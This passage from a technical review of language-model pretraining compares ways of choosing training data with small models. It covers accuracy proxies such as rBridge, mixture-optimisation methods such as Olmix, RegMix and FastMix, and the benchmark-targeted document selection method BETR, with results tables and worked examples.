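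A written solution gives the developer many more measurements than accuracy does. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, each with a worked solution of 200 tokens. Accuracy gives 500 results, each a 0 or a 1. If the model reads the solutions, the developer can record how well it predicts each of the 100,000 tokens. These predictions are not independent, so they don't contain 200 times as much information. But they can show that a model has learned more of the relevant steps from one corpus than from another, long before it completes any solution by itself.

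A proxy can predict the target better than the target's own score on a small model, because the proxy measures something slightly different but with much less noise. As models grow, the noise in accuracy matters less and the mismatch between the proxy and the target matters more. This fits the reversal that Magnusson and colleagues saw near the target's scale.

### Scoring a model on someone else's solution

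Koh and colleagues used this idea in a method called rBridge. A frontier model writes out its reasoning for each benchmark question, and the researchers compute the small model's loss on each token of that reasoning. They multiply each token's loss by a weight based on the probability that the frontier model gave to that token. The weights are meant to emphasise the essential steps of the argument over arbitrary choices of wording and layout.

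On DataDecide, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8 per cent. It needed 100 to 733 times less compute than the best of five other measures to reach the same accuracy. These figures are averages over only two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, so they are not directly comparable with results for all ten.

The choice of text seems to matter more than the weights. In a separate experiment, Koh and colleagues used measurements on a one-billion-parameter model to predict the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model after the same amount of training. They averaged R-squared over six benchmarks:

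| Measurement on the smaller model | Average R-squared |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.304 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.485 |
| Loss on a frontier model's reasoning | 0.867 |
| The same loss with rBridge's weights | 0.874 |

Nearly all the improvement came from replacing the benchmark's short or oddly formatted answers with continuous reasoning, which looks more like the text in a training corpus. However, both models trained on one corpus throughout, so any quantity that improves steadily during training would fit well, and the high R-squared is only weak evidence that the proxy can help choose between corpora.

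Patel and colleagues also score models on expert solutions, but they built 80 proxies instead of relying on loss alone. Each proxy combines one of ten measurements of how a model predicts each token with one of eight ways of weighting the tokens, for example by how common a token is or how uncertain the model is about it. One measurement is the ordinary loss, and four record whether the expert's token is among the model's top one, two, three or five predictions. The others include the token's rank and the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability.

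For a solution of T tokens, each proxy is a weighted average:

proxy = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_T m_T) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T)

Here m is the measurement at each token and w is its weight. When a lower measurement is better, as with loss, the researchers reverse the sign. They then average the result over all questions in a benchmark.

The best proxy on DataDecide was frequency-weighted top-five accuracy. In this case m is 1 if the expert's token is among the model's five most probable guesses and 0 if it is not, and w is the token's frequency across all the expert solutions. An invented example with four tokens shows the calculation for small models trained on two corpora, A and B:

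| Expert's token | Weight | In the top five, corpus A | In the top five, corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| mass | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| is | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| doubled | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The model trained on corpus A scores (0.05 + 0.01 + 0.03) / 0.10 = 0.9. The model trained on corpus B scores (0.05 + 0.03) / 0.10 = 0.8. Corpus A therefore ranks higher on the proxy, even if both models would get the question wrong.

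The best proxy gives the most weight to common words, which is surprising because most models predict these easily. A plausible reason is that models with a few million parameters are still learning common words and rarely rank unusual ones among their top predictions.

Patel and colleagues used DataDecide's existing models of 4 to 90 million parameters instead of training new ones. They ran them on solutions generated by Llama 3.3 70B and compared the resulting rankings with the target ranking on all ten benchmarks. Frequency-weighted top-five accuracy reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Matching that by measuring benchmark accuracy directly would take models that use more than a tenth of the target's compute, about 10,000 times as much.

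The proxy also beat rBridge at almost every compute budget where the researchers could compare the two. But they ran their own version of rBridge, with Llama 3.3 70B instead of GPT-4o as the frontier model, so the original might have done better. The proxy also has the practical advantage of needing only the text of a solution, so an expert can be a person or a commercial model whose token probabilities are not public.

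With small models, ranking corpora by a good proxy was far more efficient than ranking them by benchmark accuracy. This result covers multiple-choice benchmarks and target models of one billion parameters. Patel and colleagues did not test whether their proxies can select corpora for harder reasoning tasks, and DataDecide's results on mathematics suggest this would be more difficult.

### When proxies disagree

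The Apple study's suggestion depended on many proxies predicting accuracy about equally well. Patel and colleagues did not find this among their 18 reasoning models. On the six hard benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge, rBridge had an average rank correlation with accuracy of 0.33, no better than the 0.36 for loss on web text. This was despite rBridge using solutions to the benchmarks' own questions.

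The 80 new proxies also differed widely. The proxy with the best average over all six benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.81 on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, but 0.43 on HMMT, a mathematics competition. No proxy was best on every benchmark. In a separate test, the researchers looked for the proxy that would best forecast a model's accuracy later in training on each of ten easier benchmarks, and their procedure chose a different proxy for each one.

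Combining proxies worked much better. The researchers tried weighted sums of three proxies, and also a ranking support vector machine, which compares pairs of models and learns a weight for each of the 80 proxies so that the better model tends to get the higher total. The learned combination reached a rank correlation of 0.81. Learning the weights requires benchmark scores for some models and tasks, so the developer still uses benchmarks directly, but to design the proxy rather than to compare the new candidates.

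### The risk of choosing the best of 80

If a researcher tries 80 proxies and reports the best, some of that proxy's success may be luck. If all 80 were worthless and ranked the 25 corpora independently at random, each would have an expected decision accuracy of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The best would typically score about 0.67.

The result on DataDecide, above 0.85, is much too high for luck of this kind to explain. But selection could account for part of the lead over rBridge, because the winning proxy was picked over 79 alternatives while rBridge was a single method. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they selected among the proxies after the fact, and for the corpora they report no test of a proxy on benchmarks other than those used to choose it.

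They did run such a test on the 18 reasoning models. They set aside two of the six benchmarks, chose a proxy or learned a combination using the other four, and measured its rank correlation on the two it had not seen. They repeated this for all 15 ways of setting aside two benchmarks. Each time they used only a random 60 per cent of the models to make the choice, though the final score covered all 18. The table compares the results with those from choosing on all six benchmarks at once:

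| Method | Chosen on all six benchmarks | Tested on benchmarks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Best single proxy | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | not reported | 0.81 |

The drop from 0.88 to 0.78 gives an idea of how much selection can inflate a proxy's measured correlation. Most of the correlation remained, so the combinations captured something that carries over to other tasks. Selecting on less data gave unreliable results. When the researchers chose a combination of three using just one benchmark, its average correlation on the other five fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models they used.

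A proxy that works for one decision may not work for another. Frequency-weighted top-five accuracy was the best proxy for ranking corpora with tiny models. But it had a negative weight in the best three-proxy combination for ranking reasoning models, so a higher score lowered a model's predicted rank. Accuracy on common words may help distinguish between models with 4 million parameters, but nearly every large model predicts those words well.

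### From a good ranking to a good corpus

A developer usually wants the best corpus, or one close to it, and does not need the whole ranking. Decision accuracy can be misleading because it counts every pair equally. A method could rank the worst of 25 corpora first and order the other 24 perfectly. The developer would then pick the worst corpus, even though the method got only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, for a decision accuracy of 0.92.

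Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how much a decision could lose in the worst case, given the reported agreement between a proxy measurement and the real outcome. At none of DataDecide's ten model sizes up to 150 million parameters was decision accuracy high enough to guarantee choosing a corpus within one point of the best. This worst case includes mistakes that real methods are unlikely to make, since most errors will involve corpora with similar scores. But it shows that developers should ask how many points of accuracy a method's top choice loses, as well as how many pairs the method ranks correctly.

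One remedy is to use the small models only to draw up a shortlist. Koh and colleagues propose ranking all the candidate corpora with models below 100 million parameters, then training models of about one billion parameters on the best few. For the first step, training a 4-million-parameter model on each of DataDecide's 25 corpora takes only about 0.03 per cent of the compute needed to train one target model. They would use rBridge again in the second step, but if the larger models are close to the target's scale, the developer could switch to benchmark accuracy, which was the better predictor at that scale in DataDecide.

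Both methods also depend on how the developer trains the small models. DataDecide uses the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, for every corpus at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that the learning rate can determine which corpus does better. Using models of 125 million parameters, they compared a web corpus called DCLM with a version that had more of the repeated text removed. DCLM did better at one common learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one. The order reversed for both loss and average accuracy on five benchmarks, so measuring the benchmark directly would not have avoided the problem.

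In practice, developers tune a large model's learning rate to suit its corpus. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a way to predict which corpus would be best after tuning. They trained the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Across 23 data recipes, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from individually tuned models of one billion parameters. Both rankings used loss on the Pile, a varied text collection, so this result does not show whether the method also predicts benchmark scores.

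The smallest models are probably the most exposed to this problem. Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings and found that 7.9 per cent of them brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent for a 134-million-parameter model. They held the data fixed and expect research on data to need different techniques. But Patel and colleagues report their largest savings with models of about 4 million parameters, and a corpus could rank low at that size because the shared training settings did not suit it.

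## Setting the proportions of the training data

A developer who has web pages, code, books and encyclopedia articles must also decide how much of each to use. Researchers call each source or topic a domain, and a set of proportions a mixture. A developer can compare 25 finished corpora by training one small model on each, but proportions vary continuously, so the developer has to predict the scores of mixtures that no model has trained on and pick the one with the best predicted score. This search can fail because its objective, the quantity it optimises, is a poor guide to the benchmark, or because the predictions are least accurate for the mixtures with the best predicted scores.

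### From small models to a mixture

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. In their main experiments, they divided a web corpus into 24 topics, such as literature and software development, and looked for the best mixture for a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

They begin by training many small models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens drawn from its own random mixture. The random mixtures vary around the natural mixture, in which every topic has the same share as in the whole corpus. Their rule is to train at least three small models per domain, plus three more, which makes 75 for 24 topics. If compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, the 75 models together use about 7 per cent as much as the large model.

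Next they measure each small model's bits-per-byte on the reference answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering. For each task they fit a formula that predicts this score from the mixture:

bits-per-byte = c + e^(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₂₄p₂₄)

Here p₁ is the first topic's share of the training text, p₂ the second's, and so on. Fitting the formula gives c and the a's, and a more negative a means the topic helps more with the task. Suppose there are two topics, with c = 0.6, a = −1.5 for science and a = −0.5 for fiction. An equal mixture gives 0.6 + e^(−1.0), or 0.97, and a mixture with 80 per cent science gives 0.6 + e^(−1.3), or 0.87.

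Finally, a solver finds the mixture with the lowest average prediction over all 52 tasks, and the developer trains the large model on it. This works only if mixtures rank in roughly the same order for small and large models. When the researchers trained both on the same mixtures, the Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.90 when the small models had 30 million parameters and 0.73 when they had one million.

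### What the methods optimise

Many methods follow these steps with a different objective. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the loss on a single domain of the Pile, Pile-CC, which consists of general web pages. They worked with 17 domains of the Pile and trained 512 small models. The models nominally had one million parameters, but Chen and colleagues inspected the RegMix code and put the true size closer to 15 million.

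To choose this loss, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models of one billion parameters each on different mixtures and compared the loss on each domain with the models' benchmark scores. Loss on Pile-CC was the best guide, with a correlation close to 1 on HellaSwag, although they had expected Wikipedia to be. All 64 models had the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, so scale cannot explain this correlation as it can in the Apple study. Training on the resulting mixture gave an average of 47.3 per cent on 14 benchmarks, against 45.1 for proportions chosen by people and 46.8 for Pile-CC alone. Liu and colleagues had also used most of those benchmarks to pick the proxy, so those were not held out.

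*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) optimised the same loss with only one small model. It multiplies each domain's training loss by a weight that it adjusts during training. A domain's weight goes up if an update on its text would also lower the loss on Pile-CC, and goes down if the update would raise it. The large model trained on the final mixture averaged 48.2 per cent, compared with 47.2 for RegMix and 47.5 for CLIMB, a 2025 method that trains small models in rounds and narrows the range of mixtures each time. The FastMix search took 1.3 GPU-hours, and the RegMix search took 720. All the searches in this comparison targeted the Pile-CC loss, so it gives no evidence about which objective is best.

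FastMix needs a gradient, and accuracy doesn't have one. Tan and colleagues tried to estimate one by changing the mixture slightly and measuring accuracy again, but the search rarely converged. Small changes didn't affect accuracy, and larger ones gave very noisy estimates. They advise using the loss on reference answers instead. A regression avoids this problem because it can be fitted to any score, including accuracy, as long as the small models' scores are informative.

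That condition is easier to meet in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, because the models are already capable when it starts. In *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) directly optimised average scores on 12 benchmarks, using mixtures of 17 fine-tuning datasets and pretrained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Olmix optimises bits-per-byte on reference answers, which lies between a text loss and accuracy. This measure uses the benchmark's own questions but is still a proxy. In programming, for instance, the reference is one person's solution, and a model may write a correct program that looks nothing like it.

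Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, keep accuracy as the objective but predict it from losses. For each benchmark they fit

accuracy = C + A / (1 + e^(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + B))

where L₁, L₂ and so on are losses on more than 200 validation texts, and the other letters stand for fitted numbers. A second formula predicts the weighted sum of losses in the exponent from the mixture and the size of the model. Chaining the two gives a predicted accuracy for any mixture at any size, and the search maximises a weighted average over seven benchmarks. This is two-stage prediction again, with many losses in place of one.

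### Comparing objectives

To learn which objective is better, a researcher has to change only the objective. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*. They trained one small "expert" model on each of the seven domains of SlimPajama, a corpus of web pages, code, books and articles. To estimate the loss of a model trained on a mixture, they averaged the experts' probabilities for each token, weighted by the mixture. If two experts give the correct token probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, an equal mixture gives it 0.4. Adding these estimated losses to a linear regression on the proportions raised the rank correlation between predicted and true loss from 0.65 to 0.95.

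They ran the search with three objectives. The first was general loss, averaged over validation text from the seven domains. The second was loss on the questions and answers of four tasks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MultiRC. The third was the sum of the two. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on each mixture and tested it on ten other tasks. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

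| How the mixture was chosen | Perplexity on the seven domains | Perplexity on the four tasks | Average accuracy on ten other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General loss | 8.04 | 22.89 | 35.2% |
| Task loss | 10.44 | 19.96 | 38.2% |
| Sum of both | 9.26 | 20.59 | 38.3% |
| Natural mixture, no search | 8.45 | 20.81 | 37.0% |

Of the eight mixtures that Belenki and colleagues compared, the one found by searching on general loss gave the lowest general perplexity but also the lowest accuracy, worse than with no search. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the general-loss search used a different kind of regression from the other two searches. But since that regression found such a good mixture for general loss, the three-point gap in accuracy probably comes from the objective.

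General loss predicted accuracy on the ten tasks poorly because it gives each domain equal weight, including scientific papers and code, which the tasks hardly touch. Among 510-million-parameter models that differed only in their training mixture, the rank correlation between low loss and high accuracy on the ten tasks was 0.84 for the task loss and 0.28 for general loss. For loss on GitHub code, it was −0.34, so models that predicted code better tended to score worse. With a fixed amount of training, more code means less of everything else. Loss on C4, the web collection, had a correlation of 0.77 even though it doesn't use the benchmark's questions, which supports RegMix's choice of a web loss.

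This experiment shows that a proxy closer to the target can beat a more distant one. All three of its objectives were losses, so it did not test whether optimising accuracy directly would have done better.

An older result seems to favour ignoring benchmarks. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues trained a small reference model, then a second small model whose mixture kept shifting towards the domains where its loss most exceeded the reference model's. They then used the average mixture from the second run to train the large model. They applied the method to the training data of GLaM, a Google language model whose developers had used benchmark scores to help set the proportions. After two rounds of the method, eight-billion-parameter models trained on the DoReMi mixture did about as well as those trained on GLaM's, even though the evaluation included tasks that GLaM's developers had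 used for tuning.

The tie is less surprising because the two mixtures were similar. DoReMi's had 51 per cent web pages, 22 per cent conversations and 17 per cent books, and GLaM's had 42, 27 and 20. GLaM's developers had also used a crude form of direct optimisation. They based the proportions on the size of each domain and the scores of models trained on that domain alone, which ignores how domains work in combination. DoReMi has not always done well in later comparisons. Belenki and colleagues got an average accuracy of 36.4 per cent with DoReMi proportions published by earlier researchers, and 37.0 per cent with the natural mixture.

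The ADMIRE-BayesOpt experiments allow a cleaner comparison of objectives, because the researchers could apply different criteria to the same finished models. They had fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on 76 mixtures and tested them on the 12 benchmarks used for optimisation and five others. Neither the mixture that was best on the 12 nor the one that was best on the other five had the highest average across all 17. Some shortfall is inevitable, because no mixture can beat the overall winner on that average. But the result illustrates a risk of direct optimisation, since a developer who optimises for a dozen benchmarks gets a mixture suited to those benchmarks, which may not be the best on a wider set.

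In their main experiments, none of these studies compares a mixture search on a loss with an otherwise identical search on benchmark accuracy. Meng and colleagues did run their AutoData search both ways, but to select documents rather than set proportions. Comparing published scores across studies can't easily replace such a test. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, that studies also differ in their domains, their evaluation sets and how they count the resources they use. The case for optimising accuracy rather than a well-chosen loss is therefore still largely untested for pretraining mixtures.

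### Exploiting errors in the regression

Whatever the objective, the search optimises a prediction of it, so part of the winning mixture's lead may be luck, as with choosing the best of 80 proxies. If 1,000 mixtures are equally good and the regression's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01 bits-per-byte, the mixture with the best prediction will look about 0.03 bits-per-byte better than it is. Real errors are not independent, since similar mixtures have similar errors. But they are usually largest for extreme mixtures, which few of the small models were trained on, and an unrestricted search can choose them.

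The shape of the formula can also drive the search to an extreme. In the invented example with science and fiction, the predicted score keeps improving all the way to 100 per cent science. Olmix's formula behaves this way for any single task, because its lowest value is always at a mixture made of one domain, whatever the measurements were. The solver finds a sensible mixture only when it averages over tasks that benefit from different domains or when something else restrains it, so a developer optimising a single benchmark with this formula would depend entirely on those other restraints. This may also help to explain why fitting a separate formula to each task worked better in Olmix than fitting one formula to the average score (0.765 bits-per-byte against 0.774).

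Li and colleagues fitted their accuracy formula to 80 saved checkpoints, too few to determine its more than 200 weights for each benchmark. The formula's predictions were accurate for 20 further checkpoints, but the checkpoints came from several model sizes and stages of training, so differences in scale may explain much of that success.

Olmix restrains the solver in two ways. The first is a penalty for leaving the natural mixture. If q is a domain's natural share and p its proposed share, the solver minimises

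predicted bits-per-byte + 0.05 × (sum over domains of p × log(p / q))

For two domains with natural shares of 90 and 10 per cent, the penalty adds 0.026 to the total if the shares are made equal and 0.088 if they are swapped, so the solver makes such a move only if the predicted gain is larger than the penalty. In the ablation, which varied only the solver, the version without a penalty necessarily found the mixture with the best predicted score. But when Chen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on the Olmix mixtures, the mixture found with the penalty had the better actual score. They attribute this to errors in the regression and to differences between small and large models, but the experiment can't separate the two.

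The other restraint is a limit on repetition. If code makes up 5 per cent of the available text and the developer plans to train on as many tokens as there are in total, a mixture with 40 per cent code repeats every piece of code eight times. The small models see too little text to reveal the harm this does. Olmix therefore caps each domain, for instance at four repetitions, which would hold code to 20 per cent. The researchers compared three ways of applying the cap:

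| Where the cap applied | Most repetitions of any domain | Bits-per-byte of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small models' mixtures only | 5 | 0.775 |
| Solver only | 4 | 0.765 |
| Both | 4 | 0.786 |

Lowering the loss by 0.01 bits per byte doubles the probability of a 100-byte answer, so these gaps are not trivial. Capping only the solver worked best, probably because the small models could then cover a wider range of mixtures, giving the regression more to learn from. The comparison has no run without a cap, so it is better evidence of where to apply a cap than of how much capping helps.

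RegMix hedges differently, by averaging the 100 mixtures with the best predictions, which dilutes the error in any one of them. FastMix also hedges, with a penalty that pulls the mixture towards equal shares. However, Tan and colleagues write, without giving figures, that such penalties did little in their experience with industrial data, and that strict caps, such as three times a domain's original size, were the most robust solution. This doesn't directly contradict the Olmix result, since a pull towards equal shares can itself overuse a small domain.

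A developer can also test the predictions before relying on them. ADMIRE-BayesOpt trains one model at a time, refits its regression after each, and chooses the next mixture by weighing its predicted score and the uncertainty of that prediction. If the regression overestimated a mixture's score, training on that mixture corrects the estimate. One version also chooses the size of the next model, starting almost entirely with small models and moving to large ones later. This can reveal mixtures that only suit small models.

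Li and colleagues predict that as models grow, the best mixture contains more reference and textbook material and less mathematics and code. They tested this on a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token, during the last 20 billion tokens of its training. The model trained on their mixture reached a weighted average accuracy of 53.2 per cent, against 51.4 for a mixture optimised on small models and transferred unchanged. The gain was spread over most of the seven benchmarks, and their mixture also had the best average on seven held-out ones. However, it led the mixture chosen by the best rival formula that accounts for model size by only 0.6 points. Most of that lead came from HumanEval, where the two models differed by about five of the 164 problems.

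## Selecting documents that resemble the benchmark

A search over mixtures treats every document in a domain alike, although some documents on a topic will raise a model's benchmark accuracy far more than others. Measuring each document's effect would take a separate training run for every one of billions of documents. A developer who wants to choose documents one at a time therefore needs a score that takes little compute to calculate.

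One way to score documents is by their similarity to a benchmark's questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* does this in a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). Similarity is a proxy, though it uses the benchmark's own material.

### How BETR ranks documents

BETR uses a benchmark's training examples, which are sample questions published alongside the test questions. The researchers joined each question to its answer to make a short text, and sampled 10 million web documents, less than 0.1 per cent of the pool. They ran all these texts through an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists.

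For each of more than 14,000 benchmark examples, the researchers ranked the sampled documents from most to least similar. They scored each document by its best rank on any list. Suppose there are three examples, and document A ranks 5th, 900th and 950th, while document B ranks 100th on all three lists. A gets the better score, although B has the better average. Using the best rank favours documents that closely match even one example, since a page about photosynthesis can help with a biology question even if it has nothing in common with the other examples. Models trained on documents chosen this way averaged 62.2 per cent on the targeted benchmarks, against 58.2 per cent when the researchers chose documents by averaging over all the examples.

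To get into the top tenth, a document had to be among roughly the 200 closest to at least one example. Even these documents were only moderately similar to the examples, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. So BETR mostly found text on related subjects rather than copies of the questions.

Comparing every document in the pool with every example would take too much compute. The researchers instead trained a simple classifier, FastText, to distinguish the top tenth of the sample from the rest by looking at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They ran it on the whole pool and kept the highest-scoring documents, up to 10 per cent of all tokens.

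The classifier's accuracy was a poor proxy for the quality of the selection. FastText classified 75.4 per cent of held-out documents correctly, and the model trained on its selection averaged 62.2 per cent on the benchmarks. A classifier built from a language model with 302 million parameters was right 82.4 per cent of the time, but its selection led to a slightly lower average of 61.6 per cent. The researchers also skipped the ranking and trained FastText to tell benchmark examples from ordinary web pages. This task is so easy that FastText was right 99.5 per cent of the time, but the benchmark average fell to 59.7 per cent.

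The researchers compared these designs by training 7-billion-parameter models and measuring their accuracy on the targeted benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy therefore helped shape the method, even though the method never uses it to score a document.

### Gains on the targeted benchmarks

The researchers aimed one version of BETR at ten common benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, MMLU, PIQA, SciQ, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and Winogrande. They aimed another at 39 different benchmarks, including school mathematics, law-school entrance questions, reading tests and logic puzzles.

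Both versions selected documents from two pools of web text, RefinedWeb (24 trillion tokens) and Nemotron-CC (6.3 trillion). Language models produced 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's tokens by rephrasing web pages. The standard filter used for comparison, from the DCLM project, is also a FastText classifier. It favours documents that resemble answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and replies from a collection of instructions for AI assistants.

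In the largest comparison, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens from each selection. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Documents used | Ten benchmarks, RefinedWeb | 39 benchmarks, RefinedWeb | Ten benchmarks, Nemotron-CC | 39 benchmarks, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Standard filter | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
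| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

The version aimed at the ten benchmarks beat the standard filter on them by 1.7 points when selecting from RefinedWeb and 1.6 when selecting from Nemotron-CC. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because the ten-benchmark average had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points when the researchers repeated a shorter training run ten times. By the same measure, the version aimed at the 39 beat the standard filter on RefinedWeb by 0.2 points, a lead that could easily be noise.

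On RefinedWeb, more than half of the gain came from TriviaQA (4.5 points), PIQA (2.9) and HellaSwag (2.7), while the MMLU score was half a point lower than with the standard filter.

These gains seem to come from the choice of targets rather than from BETR's way of ranking documents. In a smaller experiment with 140 billion training tokens, the researchers ran BETR with the same reference texts that the standard filter uses. The resulting model averaged 60.2 per cent on the ten benchmarks, slightly less than the 61.0 per cent from the standard filter. When they used the ten benchmarks as BETR's targets instead, the average rose to 62.3 per cent.

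### How much compute targeting saves

The researchers also expressed the gains as compute multipliers. A multiplier of 1.8 means that a developer needs about 55 per cent of the compute to reach the same average accuracy. BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks had a multiplier of 1.8 over the standard filter on RefinedWeb and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. Its multiplier was 2.8 over the high-quality subset that Nemotron-CC's developers had selected, and 4.7 over unfiltered text on both pools.

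To estimate these figures, the researchers trained 53 models on each of 11 datasets, ranging from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. They used two-stage prediction, with bits-per-byte on the benchmark's answers as the proxy. They then used the resulting curves to estimate how much compute each dataset needed to reach a given accuracy, and averaged the ratios over the range of accuracies. The Apple study found two-stage forecasts less accurate than direct ones, but it extrapolated to larger models. The curves here mostly cover scales at which the researchers had trained models, so errors should matter less.

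The same bits-per-byte corresponded to different accuracies depending on the data, so each dataset needed its own fitted curve. Even a loss measured on the benchmark's own answers can therefore rank two corpora in the wrong order.

A compute multiplier can make a modest gain in accuracy look large, because accuracy rises slowly with compute. On RefinedWeb, training on ten times as much text raised the standard filter's average across ten benchmarks by 3.8 points, from 61.0 to 64.8. BETR's lead of 1.7 points is nearly half that gain.

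The multiplier also varied widely between benchmarks. On RefinedWeb, it was 17.9 over unfiltered text for ARC-Easy, 9.7 for PIQA and only 1.3 for WebQuestions. The version aimed at the 39 other benchmarks had a multiplier of 0.5 on PIQA, so it needed twice as much compute as unfiltered text to reach the same score. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents, as science facts are, and less when a skill depends on language in general.

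### Aiming at one benchmark

To see how precisely they could steer a model, the researchers used BETR to target each of the ten benchmarks separately, training 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens from RefinedWeb. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of these models, and the last column is the average over all ten benchmarks.

| BETR aimed at | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten |
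|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 58.4 | 63.2 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| HellaSwag | 74.1 | 61.5 | 68.2 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| LAMBADA | 63.7 | 53.1 | 75.5 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 52.1 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 50.8 | 59.2 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 50.4 | 67.0 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 79.7 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |
| No filter | 72.3 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 56.0 |

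Every model had the best score, or about tied for it, on the benchmark its training data was selected for, but scores on other benchmarks sometimes fell severely. Selecting for HellaSwag raised the HellaSwag score by 5.4 points compared with unfiltered text but cut the TriviaQA score by more than half. Selecting for ARC-Easy also raised the MMLU score by more than 20 points, presumably because both test knowledge of school subjects, but lowered the LAMBADA score by 8 points.

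Five of the ten single-benchmark selections gave a lower ten-benchmark average than no filter, and none matched the standard filter's 61.0. Selecting for all ten benchmarks together avoided most of the declines but somewhat lowered the best individual scores. The TriviaQA score, for example, was 8.4 points lower than when TriviaQA was the only target.

### Losses on other benchmarks

The ranking reverses on the 39 other benchmarks. On RefinedWeb, the model aimed at the ten scored 44.2 on the 39, against 46.3 for the standard filter and 46.4 for the model aimed at the 39. This was no better than unfiltered text, and on arithmetic, logic and similar problems it was worse, at 20.8 against 22.5. On Nemotron-CC, the model aimed at the ten beat unfiltered text on the 39 by 3.5 points but trailed the standard filter by 1.9. On average, then, narrow targeting did not make models worse than no selection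 would have, but it improved them less than the standard filter did.

The ten benchmarks seem varied, since they cover general knowledge, science, everyday reasoning and language. A developer could easily have used their average to measure general ability, and the model aimed at them had the best average. The researchers see the reversal as an example of Goodhart's law, and note that some other work on data selection aims at only one or two tasks.

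Using more benchmarks as targets helped. The researchers added targets from the 39 in two random orders and tested the resulting models on the ten. Going from one target to five made little difference, but accuracy then rose steadily as they added the rest. With all 39 as targets, the average on the ten was 60.9 after 140 billion tokens of training, almost the same as the standard filter's 61.0.

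However, targeting the 39 tasks barely improved results on them. It gained 0.1 points over the standard filter on RefinedWeb and 0.2 on Nemotron-CC, whereas targeting the ten benchmarks had gained 1.7 and 1.6 points on those ten. One plausible reason is that the selection had to serve 39 different tasks while keeping only a tenth of the tokens. A developer who wants broad ability may therefore gain little by targeting benchmarks instead of using a good general filter.

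A larger compute budget may ease the trade-off. The researchers varied how much of Nemotron-CC they kept when selecting text for the ten benchmarks. Keeping the top 3 per cent was best at 10²⁰ operations of training compute, and keeping the top 10 per cent was best at around 10²². They forecast that 30 per cent would be best at 10²³, but this extrapolates well beyond the largest model in the fit, and on RefinedWeb the same method gave a best fraction of only 10 per cent at that scale. A lighter filter leaves more varied text, and the researchers suggest combining it with a diverse set of targets, though they did not test whether this closes the gap on other benchmarks.

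This shift is another reason for caution about choosing data with small models. A developer who tuned the cut-off at 10²⁰ operations would filter too strictly for a much larger run. Strict filtering can also leave too little data to train on without repetition. The top 10 per cent of Nemotron-CC contains about 630 billion tokens, so training on 1.4 trillion tokens requires more than two passes through it.

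### Leakage and unequal comparisons

BETR would look better than it is if it found copies of the test questions on the web. To prevent this, the researchers targeted only the benchmarks' training examples and removed passages from RefinedWeb that shared sequences of 8 to 13 words with the ten benchmarks' test questions. With both precautions, the ten-benchmark average was 62.3. It was 62.4 when they targeted the test questions instead of the training examples, and 62.5 when they skipped the removal step. Both differences are within the noise between training runs.

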